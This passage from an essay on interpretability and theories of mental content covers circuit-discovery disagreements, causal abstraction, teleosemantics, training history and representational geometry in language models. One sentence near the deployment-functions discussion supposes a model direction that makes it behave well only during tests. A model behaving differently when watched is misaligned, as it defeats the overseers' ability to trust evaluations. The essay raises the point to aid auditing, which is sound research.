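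The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the final position between words of different frequencies. In the four larger models, the output followed the source at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because late in the network the whole vector may already contain the answer, however the model computed it. A better reason to trust the result is that when the researchers trained small transformers to use different components for two different rules, the same tests detected the difference.

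For copying, then, the disagreement seems to come mostly from the search. The method has to discard connections, and which of several dispensable ones it keeps depends on small chance differences. The researchers did not test individual features inside a head or block, so the model might still process rare and common words differently at that level.

Li and Subramani held the model and the task fixed and changed the attribution method. For each of six tasks, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples and formed a task circuit from the parts that appeared in at least half of those circuits. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the task circuits from integrated gradients and RelP had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical circuits. With integrated gradients alone, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit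 more than changing the task did.

The size of the parts mattered too. The first two rows below use integrated gradients.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit (median) | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Overlap between the two methods' circuits | 0.23 | 0.16 |

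The coarse circuits recur from example to example but are hardly specific to the task. The neuron circuits are specific to the task, but most of their neurons change with the example, and circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much the same way in Gemma-2-2B. A researcher who wants "the" circuit for addition therefore has to choose between consistency across examples and specificity to the task, though she would probably want both.

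### If the mapping can be anything

The interchange tests belong to a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. To find that part, researchers often redescribe a layer's activation vector in new coordinates, using a reversible function called an alignment map. The parts are units if the map leaves the vector unchanged, and directions if the map is a rotation. The definition also permits far more complicated maps.

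Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task if the map between them is unrestricted. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, that every layer retains enough information to identify the input, and that every possible output can be reached from every layer. The network must have enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

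Roughly, the construction works like this:

1. Because a layer's activation vector identifies the input, the map can work out what the algorithm's intermediate results would be for that input. It writes each one into its own coordinate.
2. An interchange test replaces one of these results with its value from another input. This usually creates a combination that no real input produces.
3. The map is free to turn that combination back into any unused activation vector, so it picks one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

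In effect, the map itself carries out the algorithm. The network only has to identify the input and respond to the vector the map returns.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used a simple algorithm for the indirect object task, with one variable recording the order of the names. With a complicated map, the interchange score was perfect for Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, since it assumes that the network solves the task. But the score was low when the test used names absent from training, which suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names.

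Philosophers know this problem from Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of program that steps through a fixed set of states. For example, a program might go through states A, B and A, while a wall is in slightly different physical states at three successive moments. If we label the wall's first and third states "A" and its second "B", then by Putnam's argument the wall has run the program.

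The usual reply is that the mapping must also hold for what would have happened otherwise. If a different input would have sent the program to state C, it should also have sent the wall to the state mapped to C. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly objects that relabelling a wall's states does not make it produce independent outputs for distinct inputs. David Chalmers added that a program's state should have separate components, each realised by its own part of the system. But *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that if physical states may be grouped in any way, some versions of Putnam's argument reproduce even the full pattern of what would have happened.

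Sutter and colleagues' theorem poses a harder problem than the wall does, because its mapping gets the interventions right and gives different variables different coordinates. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a result of this kind as a stronger triviality argument, which applies when the mapping is unconstrained. The theorem's conclusion is still narrower than Putnam's, because it applies only to networks that retain their inputs and solve the task, and a wall does neither.

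The natural remedy is again to restrict the mapping, for example to rotations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, scores with linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map scored nearly perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear maps, but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. A linear map may also miss what a model encodes nonlinearly, and nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

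Fixing the basis is therefore necessary, because we learn almost nothing from a perfect match if the coordinates are unrestricted. But it is not sufficient, since Méloux and colleagues used the network's own units and still found thousands of explanations.

### Settling for usefulness, or asking for more

One response is to stop expecting a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. They describe a dispute over one method. Critics said its interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and control the network's behaviour.

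This practical standard is reasonable for many purposes, but it doesn't require an explanation to describe how the network ordinarily reaches its answer. That can matter even when the only goal is control. Suppose an auditor suppresses a circuit and an unwanted behaviour disappears in every trial. The explanation meets the standard, but if the model has another route to the same behaviour, the behaviour may return on prompts the auditor did not try.

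The alternative is to add criteria, such as preferring the smallest circuit, but that preference did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. They also doubt that having one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring researchers to justify whatever they leave out by its causal effects, or to support an explanation with several kinds of evidence. Sutter and colleagues' test with new names suggests also requiring a mapping to work on inputs it was not fitted to.

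Stricter tests can increase the overlap between circuits. Using Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to get the task right with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. For the indirect object task, the lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 0.064 to 0.340 under the stricter test. But the circuits also grew from about 320 connections to about 500, probably because they now had to reproduce much more than the choice of a name. The extra agreement therefore came partly from changing what the circuit was supposed to explain.

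Showing that a part matters does not show what it does, so Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend that researchers state the part's supposed role and predict which later quantities will change, and which will not, when they intervene on it. The swap that separated the two readings of h and g was a test of this kind. Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same across conditions and networks, even if that requires a more abstract description.

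For the copying task, this description might be that some heads attend to the previous word, and others use their output to find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that 85% to 100% of this mechanism belonged to the core shared by all five versions. The description still applies when the circuits differ because it does not list every connection. Someone who wanted to disable copying completely would still need to know which connections could carry it.

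## Can theories of content say which background conditions count?

Knowing every weight in a neural network may not be enough to say what one of its units stands for, because that also depends on the conditions in which the unit works. Philosophers face the same problem when they try to explain what thoughts are about. Several of their theories specify which conditions count, and in the one that transfers most easily to artificial networks, those conditions depend on the network's training.

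### Information and its channel

The simplest theories of content hold that a mental state represents whatever it covaries with. In *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), Robert Cummins traced these theories from John Locke in the seventeenth century to Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor in the 1980s. Interpretability researchers rely on the same idea when they label a unit by the inputs that activate it. Chalmers qualifies the idea in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), writing that a state represents X when it correlates with X "under relevant conditions".

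Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) contains the most exact version. A signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. The signal has to make the fact certain, and the fact must not have been certain beforehand. This is a high standard. If 1% of the texts that activate a direction are about Belgium, its activity does not carry the information that a text is about France. Dretske did not want to lower the standard, because small errors would then build up whenever one signal passed information to another.

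No real signal could meet Dretske's standard for carrying information if every imaginable possibility counted. A voltmeter's reading depends on the stiffness of its spring as well as the voltage, and a worn spring could give the same reading at a lower voltage. Dretske treats the spring as part of the channel. Channel conditions are those that the signal depends on but that offer no relevant alternatives, so the signal carries no information about them. If the spring is stable, the reading carries information about the voltage alone, but when a technician connects the meter to a battery of known voltage, the same reading carries information about the spring.

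This is the baseline problem in another form. The unit g fires only when both of its inputs, x1 and x2, are 1. What a receiver can learn from g depends on which inputs belong to the channel.

| Background | News when g fires | News when g is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs vary independently | Both are on | At least one is off |
| x2 is always on | x1 is on | x1 is off |
| x1 is always on | x2 is on | x2 is off |
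| Something keeps the inputs equal | Both are on | Both are off |

In the top row, firing also carries the information that x1 is on, but only as part of the more specific information that both inputs are on. Dretske took a state's content to be, roughly, the most specific information it carries. By this definition, the content of the same unit's firing would be "both inputs are on" in the top row and "x1 is on" in the second.

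A theory of content therefore has to say which alternatives are relevant. Dretske allowed this to depend partly on people's interests and on what is at stake. That makes sense in a theory of knowledge, since an engineer at a power station should perhaps worry about a worn spring that a hobbyist can ignore. It helps less in working out what a network represents, because two researchers with different interests would assign different contents to the same unit.

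### Dogs, and horses in poor light

Even with the background settled, a theory that defines content by covariation can't account for mistakes. Suppose both dogs and horses in poor light cause a certain state in an animal. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes an error. But the state covaries better with "dog, or horse in poor light" than with "dog", and if that longer phrase is its content, the animal has made no error. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

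Interpretability researchers regularly face this problem. Chalmers discusses a well-known sparse autoencoder unit for Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. Other bridges can also activate the unit. Either it represents the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes misfires, or it represents a looser category that includes those other bridges, and its responses to them are correct.

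In 1981, Dretske tried to solve this problem by separating learning from later use. A child learns "dog" from clear examples while a teacher corrects mistakes, and the information that the child's mental state comes to carry during these lessons fixes its content. If a horse at dusk later triggers that state, the child has made an error. Fodor replied that a horse at dusk would also have triggered the state during the lessons, if one had appeared. Covariation depends on what would happen as well as what did, so the lessons already connected the state to both dogs and dim horses. He also doubted that there is a sharp line between learning and use. Artificial networks often have such a line, because developers usually stop changing the weights before release. But Fodor's main objection still applies to them, and researchers can test whether the horse would have triggered the state during training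 by showing it to a copy of the network saved at that stage.

Another solution is to count only covariation under ideal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. This excludes horses from the content, since nobody mistakes a horse for a dog at two metres in sunlight. However, which conditions are ideal depends on what the state represents, since sunlight is good for detecting dogs but not stars. If the state represents "dog, or horse in poor light", poor light is one of the conditions in which it should work. We would therefore have to know the content before we could list the conditions that were supposed to determine it. Cummins makes the related objection that cognitive scientists explain a person's ability to detect cats partly by what she represents, so they cannot also explain what she represents by her ability to detect cats.

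Fodor tried to avoid listing background conditions at all. On his theory of asymmetric dependence, horses seen in dim light cause the "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, these horses would stop too, but if the horses stopped causing it, dogs would still cause it. The state represents the cause on which the others depend. The theory doesn't need to say which background conditions are normal, because it relies on what would happen if these causal connections were broken.

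However, dogs cause the state through patterns on the retina. If those patterns stopped causing it, dogs would stop causing it too, but the patterns might still cause it if dogs came to look different. By Fodor's test, the state then seems to represent a retinal pattern. Fodor answered that dogs produce countless different patterns and no single one is necessary. His answer is plausible for a person's concept of a dog, but less so for a unit in an early layer of an image classifier, which may respond to just one pattern.

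It is also unclear how to apply the test to a network. A researcher could alter the weights until dogs no longer activate a direction, then check whether dim horses still do. Some alterations would stop both from activating it, and others would stop only dogs. The theory requires that only one kind of alteration be relevant, but "the smallest change" doesn't identify that kind without a way to measure the size of a change.

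### The frog and the swamp

Biologists can say that a heart that fails to pump blood is malfunctioning without referring to anyone's interests. Teleosemantics tries to explain error in representation in the same way. On this view, a trait's function is whatever its past instances did that explains why the trait still exists. A state represents a condition if its function is to carry information about that condition or to guide behaviour suited to it. The state can have this function even when it fails to perform it.

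Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the main function-based theories of content in 1984, counts as background the conditions we have to mention to explain how earlier instances of a trait performed their function when they succeeded. She calls these "Normal" conditions, with a capital N. They need not be common. An egg within reach is a Normal condition for a sperm's success, though most sperm never reach one. On her view, which conditions count is a historical fact, so it stays the same even if the animal's surroundings have changed.

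The standard test case is a frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing, including a pellet that an experimenter tosses past it. Its ancestors survived because most such things near them were flies. Millikan looks at the systems that use the frog's visual signal. Snapping helped the ancestors only when it put food in their stomachs, so in her view the signal represents food and misrepresents the pellet. Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual cells have the function of responding to. On her account, the signal represents something small, dark and moving, so it represents the pellet correctly. She thought this fitted better with how neuroscientists explain the frog's vision.

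Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle whether a frog's signal represents flies or small dark moving things. In the ancestors' environment, catching one meant catching the other, so the same frogs would have survived under either description. Millikan and Neander can reply that explanations can distinguish between descriptions that survival counts cannot, but they disagree about which explanation to use. Both accept that small dark things were usually food. Neander treats this as a background condition, while Millikan treats the presence of food as part of what the signal represents. The dispute over g is very similar, with "x2 is on" in place of "small dark things are food".

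Nicholas Shea's theory gives a way to choose. A system's task functions are outcomes that it produces reliably in varied circumstances and that natural selection, learning or the organism's survival has stabilised. The content of its internal states depends on which of their relations to the world the system exploits to achieve those outcomes. These relations may be correlations or structural correspondences. For the frog, this seems to favour "food" as the content, because the correlation with small dark things explains the frog's success only because those things were usually food. It is harder to choose between "food", "fly" and "nutritious insect", which explain the success about equally well, and Shea accepts some indeterminacy of this kind.

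Theories that rely on history also face the Swampman objection. Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by chance turns it into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home and seems to greet his friends. It has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so according to teleosemantics its states have no functions and represent nothing. Many people find this incredible. Millikan and Neander accept it because they think a theory of how actual creatures represent things need not fit our intuitions about a freak accident. On Shea's theory, Swampman's states represent nothing at first but could acquire contents once his behaviour had begun to help him survive.

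Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe the equivalent case for a language model, in which a freshly initialised model happens by chance to have exactly the same weights as a trained one. They conclude that its states are not about anything in the world, although the trained model's states may be. A file copied from the trained model is different, because its weights result from the training. The chance duplicate and the trained model would respond identically to every prompt and every ablation, so an auditor who only wants to predict what a model will do can ignore this difference in content.

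### Training as a source of normal conditions

Training might play the role for networks that evolution plays for frogs. Suppose x1 is on when a photograph shows fur and x2 is on when it was taken in daylight. A developer trains a network containing g to recognise furry animals, using only daylight photographs. Training keeps g because it tracks fur. If the network is then shown a fox at night, g stays off. On a teleosemantic view this is an error, because daylight was a normal condition in training. A second developer uses photographs from both day and night to train a network with the same weights, for a catalogue that accepts only daylight pictures of furry animals. On the same view, g now has the function of detecting fur and daylight together, so it is correct for g to stay off for the fox.

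These verdicts depend on both the training distribution, which shows which conditions were constant, and the objective, which shows what g was useful for. The weights, which are the same in both networks, record neither.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use this approach to argue that some states of language models represent things outside language. To do so, a state must carry information about something in the world and have a history of selection for carrying that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet, because people write text in response to the world and so text carries information about it. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, but they can still refer to it because their use of the word traces back, through other people, to those who have.

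The second condition is harder to meet, because a language model's initial training rewards only the prediction of the next token. The clearest argument that a model meets it concerns the later stage, when developers tune the model to give answers that people prefer. Typically, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers are predicted to rank highly. If people rank answers partly on factual accuracy, the model's success depends on how the world is. States that help the model answer accurately then persist because they carry information about the world. The model can still be wrong quite often, just as a frog can miss flies or snap at pellets.

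The argument about initial training is more tentative. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. The main example is a small model trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activation space that corresponded to whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they altered the activity to swap the owner of a tile, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

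This is good evidence that the model uses the directions to track the board. It is less clear what the training history adds. The moves so far determine the position, so "this square is mine" and "the moves so far are of a certain kind" were always true together in training. Much of the training data came from a program that made random legal moves, so often the only board was the one in that program's memory. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect such cases to be limited to a few domains, because ordinary text has much looser rules than Othello.

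The comparison with the frog is also weaker for initial training. A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry, but initial training rewards a model for predicting a falsehood whenever the text contains one. This difference matters less in later training where a program checks the model's answers against the facts, but the reward still depends on what the program can check.

### Facts outside the weights

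When two properties always occur together in training, the training signal cannot separate them. If every furry animal was photographed by day and every other picture was taken at night, the labels for "fur" and "daylight" would be identical, and so would every adjustment to the weights. But people labeling fur would have been looking at something different from people labeling daylight, and some philosophers think this difference matters.

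Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are externalists about AI systems: they hold that what a system's states are about depends on its connections to the world as well as on its internal workings. They take theories of human language, remove whatever is specific to human psychology, and apply the rest to machines. For example, they consider a program that assesses a mortgage applicant called Lucie. On the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory, a name refers to whoever is at the start of the chain of uses that led to it, so the program's record for "Lucie" can be about Lucie even if most of the information in it is wrong. Similarly, the program's verdict can be about credit risk because of how its makers connected it to what people already call credit risk.

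In the case of the photographs, this would make the output mean "fur" if the labellers were labelling fur. That is plausible for an output, because people have labelled it. It is harder to say what hidden units mean, because no one labels them and they are connected to the labellers through everything else the network learned. Even if the output means "fur", a hidden unit that contributes to it might represent fur, daylight or the brightness of the background.

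Chalmers asks more generally what would determine an AI system's attitudes. He uses "propositional interpretability" to mean explaining a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a war has started or wanting one to start. A list of active concepts would not distinguish these two states, and the difference matters greatly for safety. His long-term goal is a "thought log", a running record of a system's goals, judgements and degrees of confidence.

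Chalmers takes the problem from David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how someone could work out a man's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about him. Chalmers's version starts with a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. He describes two kinds of principle for deriving content from these facts. Principles of information are based on what causes a state, as probing is, and principles of use are based on what the state causes, as steering and patching are. Principles of information seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Principles of use do better with abstract concepts but often leave the content indeterminate, so many theorists combine the two.

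Combining information with use helps to decide between some of the rival readings of a unit. Suppose unit g fires whenever a picture shows fur in daylight, and later layers use its activity only to decide whether to answer "mammal". That use favours reading g as representing fur rather than daylight. But the combined account still relies on information, so the question of which conditions are relevant remains. Chalmers notes that teleological theories use the environment in which a system evolved or learned, while other informational theories use its current one. These can give different contents for a model released into a setting unlike its training.

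Externalism creates a practical difficulty too, because an interpreter may not know the relevant facts about the environment. Chalmers suggests using narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. An interpreter could then say that a model represents "the clear liquid around here" rather than water. This may be enough for many purposes, and it would apply equally to the model whose weights arose by chance. But "around here" still has to refer to some setting. For a language model, that might be the world its training text describes or its current user's situation, and a model under test may also have a fictional setting.

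### When training has two stages

Most chatbots go through at least two kinds of training, and a direction may have been useful for different reasons in each. Suppose initial training produced a direction that tracks whether a claim is the kind encyclopaedias make, because this helped the model predict encyclopaedia text. Suppose preference tuning then kept the direction because it helped the model give accurate answers. The direction might now represent truth, encyclopaedic style, or each at a different stage.

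Biology has similar cases, such as feathers, which probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith defended a common view in 1994, that a trait's function depends on why selection has maintained it recently. On this view, preference tuning would take priority over initial training.

But a direction can survive tuning without being selected by it, because tuning may leave the direction unchanged if the reward does not depend on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention that one popular tuning method also penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which helps it to stay fluent. That penalty could preserve a direction whether or not it tracked anything true. To test whether tuning selected the direction, researchers could repeat the tuning with a reward that ignores accuracy and see whether the direction changes. This would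 be expensive for a large model, and few people outside the company that built it would have the data.

Even if preference tuning did select the direction, there is a choice of things it could have been selected for tracking:

- what is true;
- what the people ranking the answers believe;
- what the model that predicts their rankings scores highly.

Truth and what raters accept agree on most simple questions, but they differ if, say, the raters wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If the direction represents truth, its activity on that claim is an error, but it is correct if the direction represents what raters accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a reason to choose truth, since factual accuracy was an explicit criterion. On an approach like Neander's, the score is the better candidate because the training process responded to it. This is the same argument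 as the one about the frog, and a developer who wants to build a lie detector on this direction needs to know which answer is right.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to define functions without reference to training history. A system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that, and a component has the function of doing whatever contributes to this, even if nobody knows how the component works. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because of minerals that form crack-resistant plates, and the paper holds that forming these plates was the minerals' function, although the Romans did not know about them. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions can likewise contain parts whose function is to carry information about the facts, even if its training rewarded something else, and these parts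 misrepresent when they fail to do so.

This proposal gives researchers a background they can observe, the conditions in which people use the model. The paper argues that it also fits the practical aims of much interpretability work. But a model with many uses would have many deployment functions, and its contents could change as soon as its owner found a new market for it. The proposal is also least helpful with states that nobody wants a model to have. For example, a direction that leads a model to behave well only during tests does not contribute to anything the model's designers or users intend. It may then have no deployment function, and so no content on this account, although an auditor would want to know what it represents.

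### Inputs unlike any in training

In 1986 Dretske discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets point them towards magnetic north and downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere swims upwards and dies. If its magnet represents the direction of oxygen-free water, the magnet is now wrong, but if it represents magnetic north, it is still correct and only the bacterium's surroundings have changed.

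Researchers can often say more than this about a network, because they can check what its training included. In the experiments on truth described earlier, probes from some early layers gave almost exactly the wrong answers for statements containing "not". The probes had not been trained on negated statements, but the language models' training text is full of them, so these statements fall within the models' normal conditions. It would be odd to say that these layers represent truth but fail at one of the most common words in English. The models' training history therefore gives us a reason to prefer the explanation suggested earlier, that these layers represent whether a statement's words belong together.

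A teleosemantic theory gives less guidance about new inputs. If training contained only daylight photographs, the theory can count it as an error when g does not respond to a fox at midnight. But training photographs include overcast afternoons and a few early evenings, and there is no obvious point between evening and midnight where normal conditions end. A single evening photograph among a million others would have adjusted the weights slightly. Millikan's definition counts only conditions that help to explain past success, so we would have to know whether that photograph made a difference to g. Researchers can estimate the influence of one training example, but this estimate is also an attribution, and its baseline is a training run in which the example was missing or replaced by another.

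For many purposes, a rough boundary is enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider traditional worries about the determinacy of content misguided if theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. In a later summary of their argument, they say that a theory of content for networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, account for error, identify the vehicles and help predict the results of interventions. A theory could do all this without settling every borderline case, such as a photograph taken at dusk. But it would still have to distinguish truth from what raters accept, because the two readings lead to different predictions about interventions.

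They also suggest that a network's contents may not match human concepts at all, because its training was so unlike a human life. *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* goes further and considers whether AI systems might need a fundamentally different theory of content. If contents can be alien, part of the disjunction problem may come from our vocabulary. "Dog, or horse in poor light" sounds like two things because English has separate words for dogs and horses, but a network may have learned a single category that covers both. However, if researchers may always invent a category that fits everything a unit responds to, none of its responses can count as errors. They still need the unit's history, its use or something else to determine which responses are errors.

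## Can theories of content say which basis counts?

Theories of content usually take the vehicle as given. A philosopher who asks whether a frog's visual signal stands for flies or for small dark things already knows which signal she means. An interpretability researcher often does not, because she can divide the same activation vectors into units, directions or dictionary elements, and each division gives her different vehicles. One way to avoid the choice is to assign content to whole activation vectors, which, like the café in the earlier example, stay in the same place whichever axes someone draws.

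### Content as position

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that what a network's state represents depends on where that state lies in the space of the network's possible activity, a view known as state-space semantics. One of his examples is a space of faces, simplified to three dimensions, in which faces that look alike lie close together. The view allows meanings to be similar without being identical, so two people could both be thinking about dogs even if their concepts of a dog differed slightly.

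In *All At Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) defend their 1992 objection that positions in two spaces are comparable only if the dimensions already have the same content. If one dimension of the face space were the weight of the face's owner instead of the width of the nose, faces that lie close together might not look alike. We therefore can't infer content from a position until we know what the dimensions stand for.

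Someone also has to choose the dimensions, and Fodor and Lepore see nothing in the theory to guide the choice. We could place apples in a space of colours, since typical apples are red, or place red in a space of fruits. The dimensions also need content. If it came from their position in another space, the dimensions of that space would need content, and so on without end. Churchland, as they understand him, held instead that a dimension stands for redness because of its causal connection to red things. But then a representation could stand for dogs because dogs cause it, and its position would add nothing to its content.

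For an artificial network, this is the problem of choosing a basis. The dimensions of the network's activation space are units, and the theory was supposed to explain, among other things, what those units stand for.

### Comparing distances instead

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a way to compare two networks without matching their dimensions, which they developed further in an article in 2000. It has three steps:

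1. Show the same m stimuli to both networks and record the activation vectors.
2. In each network, measure the distance between every pair of vectors, which gives m(m − 1)/2 distances.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Shifting, rotating or reflecting one network's activation space does not change the distances between its activations, and rescaling the whole space does not change how those distances correlate with another network's. The comparison works even if the networks have different numbers of units.

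Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways and trained five networks on each encoding. Correlations between networks trained on the same encoding were above 0.87. Correlations between networks trained on different encodings were above 0.8 for three of the encodings, but these had similar patterns of distances to begin with. The fourth encoding numbered the samples, and its distances were almost uncorrelated with the others'. Networks trained on it still resembled the rest, though somewhat less. This result is more interesting, but some agreement was to be expected because the numbering followed the order of the colours and all the networks had learned the same five colour names.

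The method counters the claim that such comparisons are impossible. Fodor and Lepore objected that it compares the wrong things, because the dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties such as hardness or weight. Similar activity need not have similar content. Suppose a pattern of activity in a small brain makes an animal flee. In a larger brain that contains the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, the pattern may have a different function or none.

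Different kinds of processing can also produce similar distances. If all the round objects in a test are red and all the square ones blue, a network that responds to shape and one that responds to colour can have the same pattern of distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences about mechanism could explain some contradictory findings about how closely artificial networks resemble primate vision.

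Another difficulty is that Laakso and Cottrell label each activation vector with the stimulus that produced it. Without the labels, the distances may not show which vector stands for what. Suppose the four combinations of language (French or English) and style (formal or casual) lie at the corners of a square. There are 24 ways to assign the combinations to the corners, and eight of them give the same distances between combinations. If language makes a bigger difference than style, the square becomes a rectangle, and four assignments still fit. An irregular arrangement may leave only one, but finding it requires a list of candidate contents and the distances between them. The labels avoid this problem by identifying each vector by its cause, but Fodor and Lepore had already asked why causes should not then determine content on their own.

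Even with the labels, distances do not favour any axes, because they are the same whether we describe the square by language and style or by the rotated coordinates u and v. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that a table of distances leaves out the roles of individual neurons but, with suitably adjusted noise, captures the information available along any direction. The table therefore includes every candidate direction without favouring one. If content depends only on distances, it belongs to points and regions of the space, and we need another theory to explain what a single unit or direction stands for.

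Distances also depend partly on arbitrary choices. Suppose one ReLU unit is 1 for French and 0 for English, and another is 1 for formal text and 0 for casual text. Formal French is then equally far from formal English and casual French. Doubling the first unit's activity and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it makes formal French twice as far from formal English as from casual French. Correlating the distances corrects for rescaling every unit by the same factor, but not for rescaling only one.

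### Structure alone is too easy to match

A network's states might share relations other than distance with the world. Structural correspondence theories hold that internal states can represent external things partly because relations among the states mirror relations among the things. On a map, for example, the point for Berlin lies between the points for Oslo and Rome, much as Berlin lies between those cities. The internal and external relations can also differ in kind. In a rat's hippocampus, cells that respond to neighbouring places have strong excitatory connections to each other, so strength of connection can mirror closeness in space.

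The mathematician Max Newman made the classic objection in 1928, when discussing Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. Any collection of things can have whatever structure we like, if there are enough of them. For example, Oslo is north of Berlin, and both are north of Rome. We can find the same structure in a pen, a cup and a key by defining a relation that holds from the pen to the cup, from the cup to the key, from the pen to the key, and nowhere else. The relation is contrived, but it has exactly the same pattern as "north of" has among the cities. If matching structure were enough for representation, the pen, cup and key would represent the three cities and any other three things that come in an order.

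We could exclude contrived relations, but natural ones can match by accident. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that distances in the activity space of a frog's neurons happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog obviously does not represent the asteroids. Most structural theorists therefore count only correspondences that the system exploits. Williams, drawing on Nicholas Shea, divides this into two conditions:

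- Causal sensitivity: later processing must respond to the internal relation. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their hues might mirror something in the world, but the rest of the brain would not respond to the hues.
- Success relevance: how well the system does its task must depend on how closely the internal relation matches the external one. The asteroids fail this condition, since frogs can catch flies whatever happens in that galaxy.

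### Which relations do language models use?

Williams applies these conditions to language models trained only on text, in which researchers have found many correspondences. In BERT and two similar models, for instance, words for similar colours tend to produce similar activation vectors, though the match with human colour perception is modest. The match may only reflect how people write. If people use "turquoise" and "teal" in similar sentences, a model that tracks word patterns will give the two words similar vectors, and its activation space will resemble the space of colours as a side effect.

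The most promising example of causal sensitivity concerns capital cities. Researchers found that some models get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to their activity. Adding the same vector while a model was processing "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". It had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding this vector cannot be the whole mechanism. Williams cautiously suggests that a model might compute the difference between its vectors for France and Paris and apply that difference to Poland. Later processing would then be sensitive to a relation between vectors, as the theory requires.

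Success relevance is harder to establish, because the relation between countries and capitals is similar to the relation between words that often occur together. But the two sometimes differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. Williams proposes changing a model's activation space to match either the geography or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. Performance has to be measured on the model's own task, which for a model with only initial training is predicting text, not stating facts.

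In an experiment that comes close to this, researchers used a probe to find directions for latitude and longitude in two models, then moved the activity for each city away from its correct coordinates. This made the models much worse at naming each city's country, while moving the activity towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. Williams notes that the researchers did not test the rival explanation from word statistics, and that they judged success by the true answers although the models had only learned to predict text. The experiment is good evidence that the models use these directions, but weaker evidence that the directions represent places.

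The relations a model uses can also help us choose a basis. If the same difference vector leads from France to Paris and from Poland to Warsaw, then after we rotate the whole space, the rotated vector still links each country to its capital. A theory of content based on such relations can therefore pick out a direction without relying on the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. But the directions for "capital of", "currency of" and "language of" need not be at right angles or span the space, so they may not form a basis, and a complete list of features would need more than these relations.

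### When are two vehicles the same?

If two research teams each report a direction for "capital of", they need a standard for when two vehicles are the same to tell whether they have found the same thing. Mace argues in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that neuroscience has no agreed standard. This matters because some philosophers hold that vehicles are real even if content depends on our interests. A common reason to think a pattern of brain activity is real is that researchers find it again with other instruments, at other times and in other brains. But two patterns are never exactly alike, so someone must decide which similarities count.

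For example, a neuron might fire five times when an animal sees a picture and five times when it sees the same picture a day later, but with different timing. The same vehicle has recurred if the vehicle is the firing rate, but not if it is the precise timing. Mace argues that better instruments would not remove the problem, because we would check a new instrument by whether it finds the same patterns as other reliable ones.

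In artificial networks, researchers can measure activity exactly and repeat a run as often as they like, but they still need a standard of sameness. The options differ for each kind of vehicle:

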